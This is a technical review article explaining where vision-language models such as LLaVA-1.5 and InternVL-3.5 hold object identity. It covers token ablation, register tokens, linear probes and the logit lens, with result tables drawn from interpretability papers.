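# Where multimodal transformers hold visual information, in images and in video

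## What is being located, and in what kind of model?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "What is on the table?", a VLM may answer "a cup". Most open VLMs join a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a few hundred vectors (lists of numbers), to a language model, which receives those vectors along with the question. Both are transformers, which pass a sequence of vectors through a stack of similar layers. Somewhere between the pixels and the word "cup", numbers inside the model come to depend on the cup in the picture, and the answer depends on those numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, try to find where this happens.

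Their answers depend on what counts as a place in the model and on what counts as an object's identity. Both are easier to explain using a particular model as an example.

### One image and one question through LLaVA-1.5

Much of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, which connects an existing vision encoder to an existing language model through a small network. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the model. Although it is now old, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) still uses it as a simple baseline because each of its visual tokens represents exactly one patch of the image.

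The image must first be made into a square of 336 × 336 pixels. Schaumlöffel and colleagues pad it, while Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, crop it. Cropping may remove an object near the edge of a wide photograph, whereas padding keeps it.

The encoder cuts the 336 × 336 pixel square into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, giving 24 × 24 = 576 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch (14 × 14 pixels × 3 colour channels = 588 numbers) into a vector, and the encoder's layers then revise all the vectors together. This encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to give similar vectors to an image and its caption. It has 24 layers, compared with 32 in the language model of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). CLIP also computes one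 extra vector for the whole image, called the class token, but LLaVA passes on only the 576 patch vectors.

The projector then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives the step as H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the result. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. Both versions process each vector separately, so the projector moves no information between patches. It does change the vectors' length to match that of the language model's word vectors. In the configuration that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes, 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers become 576 vectors of 5,120. These projected vectors are the visual tokens.

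A tokenizer splits the question into text tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table supplies one vector for each. The text tokens follow the visual tokens in a single sequence, so a ten-token question makes a sequence of 586 vectors, nearly all of them visual. The language model, Vicuna, processes the sequence layer by layer. After the last layer, its output matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. Neo and colleagues say the language model holds more than 95% of all parameters in the 7-billion version, which is partly why they study it rather than the encoder.

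### Residual stream, attention heads and the causal mask

Every layer of the language model updates the vector at each position by addition:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention part, and $f_i^{l}$ is the output of its feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another.

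Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original input vector and everything the layers have added since, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. They believe that part of the stream at one position often stores information about other tokens. If they are right, the vector at a cup's position may hold information about more than the cup, and information about the cup may be stored at positions well outside its outline.

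The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

An attention head uses learned matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect these vectors for all positions. The head scores position $j$ for position $i$ by taking the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, then dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. Elhage and colleagues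 point out that the weights determine which positions a head draws on, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it takes from them. A plot of the weights therefore doesn't show what information the head moves.

The term $M$ is the causal mask. It is zero where $j$ is at or before $i$, and minus infinity where $j$ comes later, which makes the corresponding weight exactly zero. Each position in the language model can therefore attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model needs this mask because it is trained to predict the next token, which would be trivial if a position could attend to that token. A vision encoder such as CLIP's is trained by comparing whole images with whole captions, not by predicting the next patch, so it has no mask and every patch can attend to every other.

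This difference affects any claim about location. By the time the visual tokens reach the language model, the vector for a cup patch has already passed through more than twenty encoder layers with access to the rest of the kitchen. Only experiments can show whether it still mainly represents the cup. In the language model, visual tokens are ordered row by row from the top left, so a token in the top row can receive nothing from the rows below it. Because the image comes before the question, no visual token can attend to the question. The vectors at the visual positions are therefore the same in every layer whatever the user asks, and any selection of information relevant to the question has to happen at the text positions.

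### How a newer design differs

In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a model that keeps the sequence of encoder, projector and language model. Its encoder turns a square of 448 × 448 pixels into 32 × 32 = 1,024 vectors. The model then merges each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one, which leaves 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. InternVL3.5-Flash, a variant that needs less compute, can reduce the number of tokens to 64.

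Larger pictures go in as several such squares, a scheme that dates from InternVL 1.5. The program compares the image's proportions with those of 35 possible grids of one to twelve tiles and picks the closest. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an 800 × 1300 pixel image, which the program resizes to 896 × 1344 and divides into six tiles of 448 × 448. A thumbnail, the whole picture shrunk to another square of that size, supplies the overall layout. At 256 tokens each, the seven squares come to 1,792 visual tokens. A cup in that picture occupies some tokens in the thumbnail and others in one or more tiles, so the language model can receive the same object twice even from a still image.

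Token counts depend on both the model and its settings. With at most twelve tiles, InternVL-3.5 reaches 3,328 visual tokens, and it adds the thumbnail only when there is more than one tile, as Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*. Interpretability researchers often use fewer tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues allow six, while *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) restricts InternVL-3.5 to a single view of 256 tokens. Two results for InternVL-3.5 may therefore be based on rather different inputs.

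Some recent models depart further from the LLaVA pattern. According to Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-VL uses a mechanism called DeepStack to feed vectors from several depths of the encoder into matching layers of the language model. An experiment that alters only the input tokens therefore doesn't change the visual information that enters at the other layers.

### The three coordinates of "where"

A location in such a model is specified by token position, layer, and component. The token position may be a patch of the cup or the background, a word of the question, or the last position before the answer. The layer matters because the vector at each position changes from layer to layer. The component is the attention head or feed-forward part that reads or writes the information. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 576 visual positions and 32 layers, which gives more than 18,000 vectors for one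 image, not counting individual heads.

Many claims fix only one or two of the coordinates. "The cup's identity is in the cup's tokens" might be true at the input to the language model and false twenty layers later, after attention has copied the information to the text positions. Neo and colleagues and Schaumlöffel and colleagues both replace visual tokens at the input, so their experiments provide evidence about position at the start of the language model, but little about which layer or head reads those tokens. A smaller problem is that conventions for counting layers differ. Neo and colleagues refer to 33 layers in a model with 32, apparently because they count the input vectors as a layer.

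### Three things called identity

"Object identity" can mean an object's category, such as "cup", or the binding of features to one object. Suppose a picture shows a red cup and a blue bowl. A model that registers "cup", "bowl", "red" and "blue" as four separate facts has the categories right, but it would register the same facts for a blue cup and a red bowl. To answer "What colour is the cup?" reliably, it also needs information about which colour belongs to which object.

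Individual identity is distinct from category, colour and shape. In a video where a hand slides one of two identical white cups past the other, the cups match on all three properties in every frame, and only their history tells them apart. To say where the cup that started on the left ended up, a model has to treat that cup's tokens in one frame and its tokens in the next as belonging to the same object, even though they sit at different positions in the sequence.

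Success on category is weak evidence of success on the other two. Neo and colleagues selected photographs with a single instance of the target object, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues used images with several objects but only one of the queried category. The choice is sensible because it leaves no doubt about which object a result concerns, but it also means that the models never had to tell apart two objects of the same category. Schaumlöffel and colleagues go a little further by requiring their models to give the object's position, which links a category to a place, but only when the image has one object of that category. A video with only one cup is a similarly weak test of individual identity, because a model can appear to follow the cup by finding "a cup" afresh in every frame.

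### Readable information and used information

If a small classifier trained on a model's vectors at some layer accurately predicts "cup", then those vectors contain information about the cup in a form the classifier can use. The model's later layers may never use that information.

Neo and colleagues decoded the vectors at certain background patches in a photograph of a bunch of apples into words and found numbers, possibly the count of the apples. They then replaced those tokens at the input with an uninformative vector. The model's description of the picture did not change, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, which suggests that the language model's own processing had put them there. This is one informal case, and the unchanged description does not rule out that the model would have used those positions to answer a direct question about the number of apples.

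Conversely, failing to decode information is poor evidence that it is missing. Visual tokens fresh from the projector don't decode to sensible words, according to earlier work that Neo and colleagues cite. Yet when researchers replace the tokens that cover an object, the model often fails to name it.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the result is informative as long as the intervention was narrow enough. If it doesn't, the evidence is weaker, because the model may hold the same information in two places, as InternVL-3.5 does from the start whenever a cup appears in both a tile and the thumbnail. Researchers also need to distinguish whether a component can carry the information from whether the model needs that component. Schaumlöffel and colleagues tested both. They ranked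 attention heads by how far copying in each head's output from another run shifted the model towards the correct answer, then removed the top-ranked heads to see whether performance depended on them.

### Methods, and why the models are open ones

The experiments fall into four families.

- In ablation, the researcher replaces chosen tokens with an uninformative vector, or silences chosen components, and measures what the model can no longer do.
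- In probing, the researcher reads a property from internal vectors, either with a simple trained classifier (a linear probe) or by applying the model's own output matrix to them (the logit lens).
- In attention analysis, the researcher inspects the attention weights between tokens, or forbids chosen tokens to attend to others in chosen layers (attention knockout) and measures the effect on the answer.
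- In activation patching, the researcher copies an internal vector from a run on one input into a run on another and watches whether the answer follows.

Probing and inspecting attention weights do not change the model's computation, so on their own they cannot show that the model uses the information. The other procedures intervene in the computation.

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, to record or overwrite its vectors or edit its attention mask. Outsiders can't do this through a commercial service that returns only text. The evidence therefore comes from models with published weights, such as LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, and mostly from small ones. The InternVL-3.5 family ranges from 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, but Schaumlöffel and colleagues use the 8-billion model, and *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* uses the 14-billion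 one. It is largely unknown how far these findings apply to the largest open models, or to commercial models whose designs are not public.

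## Which image tokens carry an object's identity?

If a cup covers sixteen of LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, its category may be held in the sixteen tokens over the cup, but the encoder passes information between patches and could have copied "cup" to any of the others. Neo and colleagues tested two hypotheses. The first is that the category sits mainly in the object tokens, the visual tokens whose patches overlap the object. The second is that it sits in a few background tokens that hold information about the picture as a whole. They overwrote tokens and counted the answers that went wrong.

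### Register tokens

The second hypothesis comes from research on image encoders. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) mainly studied DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without labels or captions. About 2% of DINOv2's output vectors had a norm (length) roughly ten times that of the others. These vectors belonged to patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background.

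The team then trained simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could identify the patch's position 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token and 41.7% of the time from an ordinary one. High-norm tokens were better for predicting the class of the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, they gave 79.1% accuracy and ordinary tokens gave 17.1%, though on ImageNet the gap was only 69.0% to 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder discards the content of redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. When they added a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained the encoder, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. Later researchers often call the high-norm patch tokens themselves "register tokens".

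Register tokens might be especially useful to LLaVA. It leaves out CLIP's class token, so the registers could be the most compact description of the picture that reaches the language model. If the language model relied on them, overwriting the cup's tokens would do little harm, while overwriting three or four background tokens would do a lot.

### How token ablation works

Token ablation, as Neo and colleagues carry it out, has four steps.

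1. The encoder and projector turn the image into visual tokens $e_1, \dots, e_N$, with $N = 576$ in LLaVA-1.5.
2. The researcher chooses a set $S$ of positions that might hold the information.
3. The researcher overwrites the tokens in $S$ with one fixed vector $\bar e$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$e_i' = \bar e \;\; (i \in S), \qquad e_i' = e_i \;\; (i \notin S)$$

4. The language model answers the same question with the original and with the altered tokens, and the researcher counts how many correct answers become wrong.

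The vector $\bar e$ is the average of all visual tokens from 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Visual tokens typically have much larger norms than text tokens, so a vector of zeros would be very different from the language model's usual input in those positions, and a wrong answer might only show that the unusual input had disrupted the model. The average vector carries no information about the particular picture but still resembles a visual token, although its norm is smaller than is typical because the tokens being averaged vary. Overwriting randomly chosen tokens with the same vector shows how much damage the replacement does by itself.

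To choose the object tokens, the researcher maps the object's outline onto the grid of patches. Suppose an object spans pixels 100 to 150 from the left and 200 to 240 from the top of the 336 × 336 square. Patches are 14 pixels wide, so 100/14 ≈ 7.1 and 150/14 ≈ 10.7, and the object touches columns 7 to 10, counting from zero. The same division gives rows 14 to 17, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 object tokens. Row $r$ and column $c$ correspond to token $24r + c$, so the object tokens form four separate runs in the sequence, from tokens 343–346 to tokens 415–418. Adding a border one token wide makes the block 6 × 6 = 36 tokens, and a border of two makes it 64.

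Even without a border, the block is larger than the object. A rectangle of 50 × 40 pixels covers 2,000 square pixels and sixteen patches cover 3,136, so over a third of the ablated area is background.

### What happens to the answers in LLaVA-1.5

Neo and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. They chose pictures with fewer than four labelled objects, including one that covered 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels and was the only one of its kind in the picture. A model may guess an object from the rest of the scene, so they also made a copy of each picture with that object hidden under noise. They kept the 4,318 pictures for which the model identified the object in the original but not in the copy.

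They asked the model to describe the image and checked whether the description contained the object's name. They also asked "Is there a [object] in this image?" and checked whether "Yes" became "No". Finally, for 100 hand-picked images, they asked questions such as "What is on the bed?", began the answer with "It is a", and compared the next token.

Integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributes to an output, served as a demanding baseline. Here the output was the score for "Yes". The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers that became incorrect.

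| Tokens overwritten | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and one-token border | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Object and two-token border | 60 | 77% | 64% | 92% |
| Chosen by gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Register | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The object and its immediate surroundings matter far more than 40 random tokens, and more than the 40 tokens that the gradient method ranks highest. Some gradient-chosen tokens may also lie on the object, so the second comparison does not cleanly separate the object from the rest of the image. The object's advantage is less clear without the border. Overwriting 20 gradient-chosen tokens makes the model lose 33%, 21% and 18% of answers, so overwriting the 12.6 object tokens does clearly more damage only on the open questions.

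The LLaVA-1.5 figures may rest on a small sample. Every description and yes/no figure is a whole multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 in the random rows, which suggests a sample of about 40 pictures rather than 4,318. This is an inference from the rounding, which the paper doesn't discuss. If it is right, the 72% and 49% in the description column are 28 and 19 pictures out of 39, which is rather few for ranking the two methods. The results for LLaVA-Phi, a similar model with a different language model, are reassuring because they rank the methods in the same order and include a yes/no loss of 0.2%, which implies a sample of nearly 500 pictures or more. Ablating object tokens with a one-token border makes LLaVA-Phi lose 83%, 86% and 96% of answers, compared with 61%, 27% and 57% for 40 gradient-chosen tokens and 8%, 0% and 2% for register tokens.

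### Do the register tokens contain the category anyway?

LLaVA-1.5 can evidently name most of these objects without the register tokens, but those tokens may still contain information about category. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) found three to five tokens per image in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with an encoder norm above 100, while most were below 60. They trained a linear probe on the average of these high-norm tokens, using pictures with a single instance of one of ten common categories. The probe identified the category 86.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a probe on the average of five randomly chosen other tokens.

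This result is weaker evidence for the register hypothesis than it looks, because five random tokens will often miss the object. The comparison is therefore mostly between registers and background patches, and shows little about how registers compare with object tokens. The high-norm tokens also held almost no information about where the object was. The probe identified the object's quadrant from them with 31.0% accuracy, compared with 29.5% from the other tokens and 25% by guessing.

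In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite about LLaVA-1.5, that its high-norm tokens are largely redundant and carry little information about the particular image. They averaged these tokens within each of 1,000 images and found that the cosine similarity between different images' averages was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

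The two findings can both be correct. Suppose the average for each image is a shared vector $s$ plus an image-specific part $\delta$, of the same length in every image and at right angles to $s$ and to the specific parts of other images. The similarity between two images is then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

If $\delta$ is a tenth as long as $s$, the result is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A linear probe can discard the shared part $s$ and decode the category from $\delta$.

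In a more telling experiment, Fan and colleagues removed the high-norm tokens before they reached the language model. LLaVA-1.5's average score over a set of benchmarks went from 52.7 to 52.8, and its score on tests of hallucination, one of which asks whether particular objects are present, stayed at 61.1. The experiment also fills a gap in the ablation by Neo and colleagues, who identified registers by the norms of the visual tokens after the projector. The projector might change which tokens have the largest norms, and Fan and colleagues avoided this by selecting tokens by their norms in the encoder.

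Definitions of a register vary between papers. Darcet and colleagues used a norm cutoff of 150 for DINOv2, and Fan and colleagues used 75 for CLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% of norms in each model, so it finds outliers in any model, whether or not those tokens do anything special.

Registers may still matter for some questions. When Luo and colleagues gave the language model only the high-norm tokens, it did well on questions about the whole picture in simple images. It did better without those tokens on questions about details of complex images. Registers may also matter inside the encoder. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, to fewer than ten neurons. They could move the high norms to any patch, or to an extra token outside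 the image, by editing those neurons' activity. Silencing the neurons cut the encoder's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. An ablation after the projector cannot detect this role, because the encoder has already run.

Neo and colleagues tested only small objects, which also affects how widely the null result applies. A summary of a whole scene is more likely to include its main subject than a small cup in the corner. A later study included much larger objects.

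### Naming objects and drawing boxes

Schaumlöffel and colleagues repeated the ablation on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on InternVL-3.5, with objects covering 0.4% to 60% of the image. They corrected errors in COCO's labels and kept only objects that were the sole instance of their category, which gave 6,403 objects in 3,560 images. For a control set, they erased each object and used LaMa to fill the hole with plausible background, which avoids leaving a patch of noise in the object's shape. They kept a pair of images only if all three models identified the object in the original and missed it in the edited version, which left 2,248 objects in 1,720 images.

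In the first task, the models listed all the objects in the picture, choosing from COCO's categories. In the second, the prompt named the category and the model gave the coordinates of a box around the object. The score for a box depends on intersection over union, the area the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the correct box is 50 × 40 pixels and the model's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right, the shared area is 1,600 square pixels and the total is 2,400, a ratio of 0.67. The score averages success at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and this box passes only the first.

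The figures below are scores in percent, so lower numbers mean more damage.

| Tokens overwritten | LLaVA-1.5 7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5 7B, boxes | InternVL-3.5 8B, naming | InternVL-3.5 8B, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 35.3 | 83.3 | 72.6 |
| Object | 19.4 | 5.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Object and one-token border | 11.3 | 0.7 | 23.7 | 3.8 |
| Chosen by gradients (8%; InternVL 16%) | 44.0 | 15.8 | 71.0 | 16.2 |
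| Random (8%; InternVL 16%) | 56.6 | 35.1 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| Register | 59.5 | 35.1 | 83.4 | 72.6 |

Overwriting the registers makes essentially no difference in any of the three models, even with larger objects. Overwriting the object tokens removes about 84% of the box score in each model. The naming score drops less, falling by 67% in the smaller LLaVA, 52% in the 13-billion-parameter version and 60% in InternVL. The pattern is similar on Pascal VOC, another collection of labelled photographs, although InternVL still names 53% of the objects there after their tokens are overwritten, down from 97%.

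Schaumlöffel and colleagues also shrank the region they overwrote, leaving the outermost object tokens intact. The smaller LLaVA's naming accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 55.3%. The drop must be small partly because the experiment overwrote few or no tokens of small objects. Shrinking a 4 × 4 block by one token on each side leaves four tokens to overwrite, and shrinking it by two leaves none. For large objects, the outermost tokens may be enough to identify the object.

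For InternVL-3.5, the ablation can also target the thumbnail (the global view) and the tiles (the local view) separately. Naming dropped by 9.5 points when the object's tokens were overwritten only in the thumbnail, and by 6.6 when they were overwritten only in the tiles. Overwriting both lowered it by 50.1 points, about three times the sum of the separate drops. For naming, the two views look redundant, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues call them complementary. Either copy is nearly sufficient, and in most cases the category is lost only when both are overwritten.

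The term "complementary" fits the box results better. Overwriting the thumbnail's object tokens lowered the box score by 36.4 points, and overwriting the tiles' object tokens lowered it by 9.7. Both views mattered for small objects, where the drops were 64.8 and 54.3 points. For large objects, overwriting the tiles' tokens raised the score by 6.5 points.

### Does the arrangement of the object tokens matter?

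To draw a box around an object, the model must determine how far the object extends, as well as its category. Schaumlöffel and colleagues propose that it does this by "containerization", in which the object tokens together mark out a region and the model draws a box around it. On this account, the order of the tokens inside the region hardly matters.

To test this, they artificially enlarged each object by filling a ring of tokens around it with random copies of the object's own tokens. In the earlier example, sixteen object tokens would gain a ring of twenty copies, and a face might end up with part of an eye below its mouth. The predicted boxes grew accordingly. With one added ring, they best matched the correct box enlarged by one token, and with two rings, the correct box enlarged by two. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone, because copying object tokens into the background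 made the model's predicted box larger.

In a second test they shuffled tokens at the input to the language model, either across the whole picture or only within the object.

| Box score (%) | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL-3.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| Shuffled across the picture | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

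The containerization claim fits both LLaVA models well but not InternVL. Shuffling the tokens within the object roughly halves InternVL's score, yet the paper describes this as only a slight drop compared with a full shuffle. InternVL's boxes do follow the enlarged objects in the padding test, so the region must matter to some extent, but the order of the tokens inside it matters too.

The paper does not establish why the models differ. LLaVA's boxes may be too rough to depend on fine structure, so shuffling would do little to make them less precise. Or InternVL's object tokens may contain information about which side of the object they came from, so that shuffling puts false edges in the middle. Either way, containerization is a fair description of LLaVA-1.5 but an incomplete one of InternVL.

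Token order had little effect on how well the models named objects. Shuffling all the image tokens raised LLaVA's naming scores by 4.3 and 1.7 points and lowered InternVL's by 2.1. The tokens therefore seem to carry an object's category regardless of their position in the sequence.

### The border and the answers that survive

In the experiment by Neo and colleagues, overwriting a one-token border around the object as well as the object's own tokens raised the loss on open questions from 33% to 87%. Most likely, the encoder had already written information about the object into neighbouring tokens. In many of those pictures, the model could still answer correctly when only the object's own tokens were overwritten, but not when the border was overwritten too. A border matters less for larger objects. It nearly triples the number of tokens overwritten for the small objects in that study, and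 nearly doubles it for the larger ones used by Schaumlöffel and colleagues.

The border tokens also contain the object's real surroundings, such as the table under a cup, which help to identify it. Overwriting only the border tokens would help to separate the two explanations, but neither study reports that test. The evidence better supports the claim that an object's identity is carried by tokens in and immediately around the object than the claim that it is carried by the object's own tokens alone.

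To test how much one token can hold, Fan and colleagues drew objects small enough to fit inside a single patch. In a group of 30 such images, LLaVA-1.5 recognised six objects, and for five of them it also answered questions about colour and number. They take this as evidence that a single token can hold several properties at once. It may well be, but the encoder can still spread information about an object to other tokens, even when all its pixels are in one patch.

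Ablating an object's tokens and a two-token border around them still left 36% of LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers correct. Neo and colleagues had excluded pictures in which the model recognised the object under noise, so information that had spread further across the picture is a more likely cause than guessing from context. A bias towards "Yes" could also contribute. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that their models reported an erased object as present in 56% to 70% of cases when asked a yes/no question, and in 27% to 45% when asked for a list.

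That second range makes the answers that survived ablation hard to interpret. With the object and a two-token border overwritten, the models still named 11% to 21% of the objects, fewer than they named by mistake when the object was absent. The control set should have removed such guesses. But if that set contained only objects that every model had identified, the baseline should be near 100%, and the smaller LLaVA's is 58%. Perhaps the selection used a different prompt, or the ablation figures come from the larger set. If they come from the larger set, guessing from context could explain all the remaining correct answers.

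The filters also limit the conclusion because they keep only images in which the answer depends on seeing the object, and discard those in which the background is enough to suggest it, as a kitchen suggests a cup. Ordinary use includes both kinds of image, so background tokens probably contribute more to a model's answers there than they did in these experiments.

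## In what form is the identity held, layer by layer?

Token ablation shows which visual tokens LLaVA-1.5 needs to name a cup, but not what form the information in them takes or how it changes across layers. To find out, researchers record the vectors at the visual positions after each layer and try to decode them with a trained classifier or the model's vocabulary.

### Linear probes and their controls

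A linear probe takes the vector $h$ at one position and layer and computes a score for each possible answer:

$$y = Wh + b$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per answer, and $b$ has one number per answer. The prediction is the answer with the highest score. Suppose $h = (2, 1, 3)$. If "cup" has weights (0.5, 0, 1) and $b = 0$, its score is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. If "bowl" has weights (1, 1, −0.5) and $b = 0.5$, its score is 2 + 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%.

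The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples (the training set) without changing the model, then measures the probe's accuracy on new examples (the test set). Training a separate probe for each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

High accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity to memorise more than what the vectors encode. A probe for COCO's 80 categories on vectors of 5,120 numbers has 409,600 weights, which is enough to memorise a lot. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this while studying whether vectors from the text model ELMo encode parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cup" might always count as a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these random labels, which it can do only by recognising each word and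 memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control, which measures memorisation. This is a good reason to keep probes linear.

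The comparison between layers raises a more serious problem for locating a property. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore not be the one that represents the property best.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to this control task because it always gives a word the same label. In real sentences, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The task may therefore be rather trivial and not much like language.

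The method also doesn't transfer neatly to images, because visual tokens don't recur the way words do. Testing on new photographs already exposes a probe that has only memorised its training tokens. A bigger danger is that a probe for "cup" learns to detect kitchens instead, and pictures with the cup erased would be a better control for that.

### The logit lens

A language model normally applies its output matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer, to score every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for text models, applies the same matrix to the vector at any position $i$ and layer $l$:

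$$\text{scores} = W_U\, h_i^{l}$$

The lens does the same calculation as a linear probe, without $b$ and using weights the model already has. It can't learn the task from labelled examples, so it avoids the problem that control tasks address. But it can only decode information that is already in the form the output matrix uses.

The vector from the earlier example, $h = (2, 1, 3)$, shows the difference. Suppose the output matrix has the weights (1, 0.5, 0) for "table", (0.5, 1, 0) for "cup" and (−1, 1, 0) for "the". The scores are then 2.5, 2 and −1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 61%, 37% and 2%. The lens returns "table", although the probe gave "cup" a probability of 88%. Most of the probe's evidence for "cup" came from the third entry, which has zero weight in this output matrix. A later layer could still use that entry, or copy its content into the other two.

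With real output matrices, nearly all directions probably have some effect on the word scores, but some may affect them too weakly for the right word to rank first. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the same warning about the lens and adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10.

### What LLaVA's object tokens decode to

Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, using 170 COCO photographs with objects about half the width and a third of the height of the picture. For each photograph, they found the layer at which the most object tokens had the correct category as their top word. That layer was 25.7 on average, out of 33 by their count, and an average of 23.7% of the object tokens decoded to the category there.

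An object that fills a sixth of the picture covers 96 of the 576 tokens, so about 23 of them would name it, which is plenty for a model that needs the name only once. This estimate is somewhat high because it uses the best layer for each photograph, and any single layer would give a lower rate. The same procedure on 253 photographs gave a rate of 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller model from a different family, where the best layer was on average 25.1 out of 29.

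One possible reason most object tokens fail to decode to the category is that some don't contain it. A patch from the middle of a sweater shows only knitted wool, so its token may mainly describe the wool. But this can't be the whole explanation for the early layers, because ablation shows that, at the input, the object tokens already carry what the model needs.

Other tokens decode to relevant words that the count misses. Neo and colleagues found "swe", the beginning of "sweater", and "diam" and "cross" for the pattern on it. On a child's face they found "look" and "gaz" rather than "face", and in another picture they found the words for "year" and "month" in Chinese and Korean. The output matrix is trained to predict the next token, so it may also return a continuation. For example, *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found that a visual token over the printed word "couch"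 decoded to "potato". *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) addresses such problems by reading a visual concept from a set of related words, because a concept's name may span several tokens and a picture may suggest several names.

The depth at which the word appears also varies between objects. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens sampled from a plate were uninformative until the middle layers, where they decoded to "plate", "white" and "round". Tokens from a hat and a bowl decoded to the right word in the earliest layers, while "red" and "glass" came later. Three objects with five tokens each are too few to establish a rule, but they show that averaging the best layer across objects hides large differences.

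Finding a word at a position doesn't prove that the information entered the model there. In the apples picture, ablating the tokens of the numbers in the background didn't remove the information about them.

Token norm also affects heat maps made with the lens. A longer vector gives larger scores for the same direction, so high-norm tokens can stand out whatever they contain. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes this effect by scoring each visual token only by its angle to a word's output vector.

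### Visual tokens compared with words in context

The remaining possibility is that early visual tokens hold the category in directions that the output matrix barely reads. Krojer and colleagues tested this by comparing the tokens with vectors of words in context instead. They ran nearly three million short image captions through the language model and stored the word vectors at eight layers. Each vector represents a word in a particular caption, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". LatentLens then finds the stored vectors, at any of these layers, that are closest in direction to a visual token's vector.

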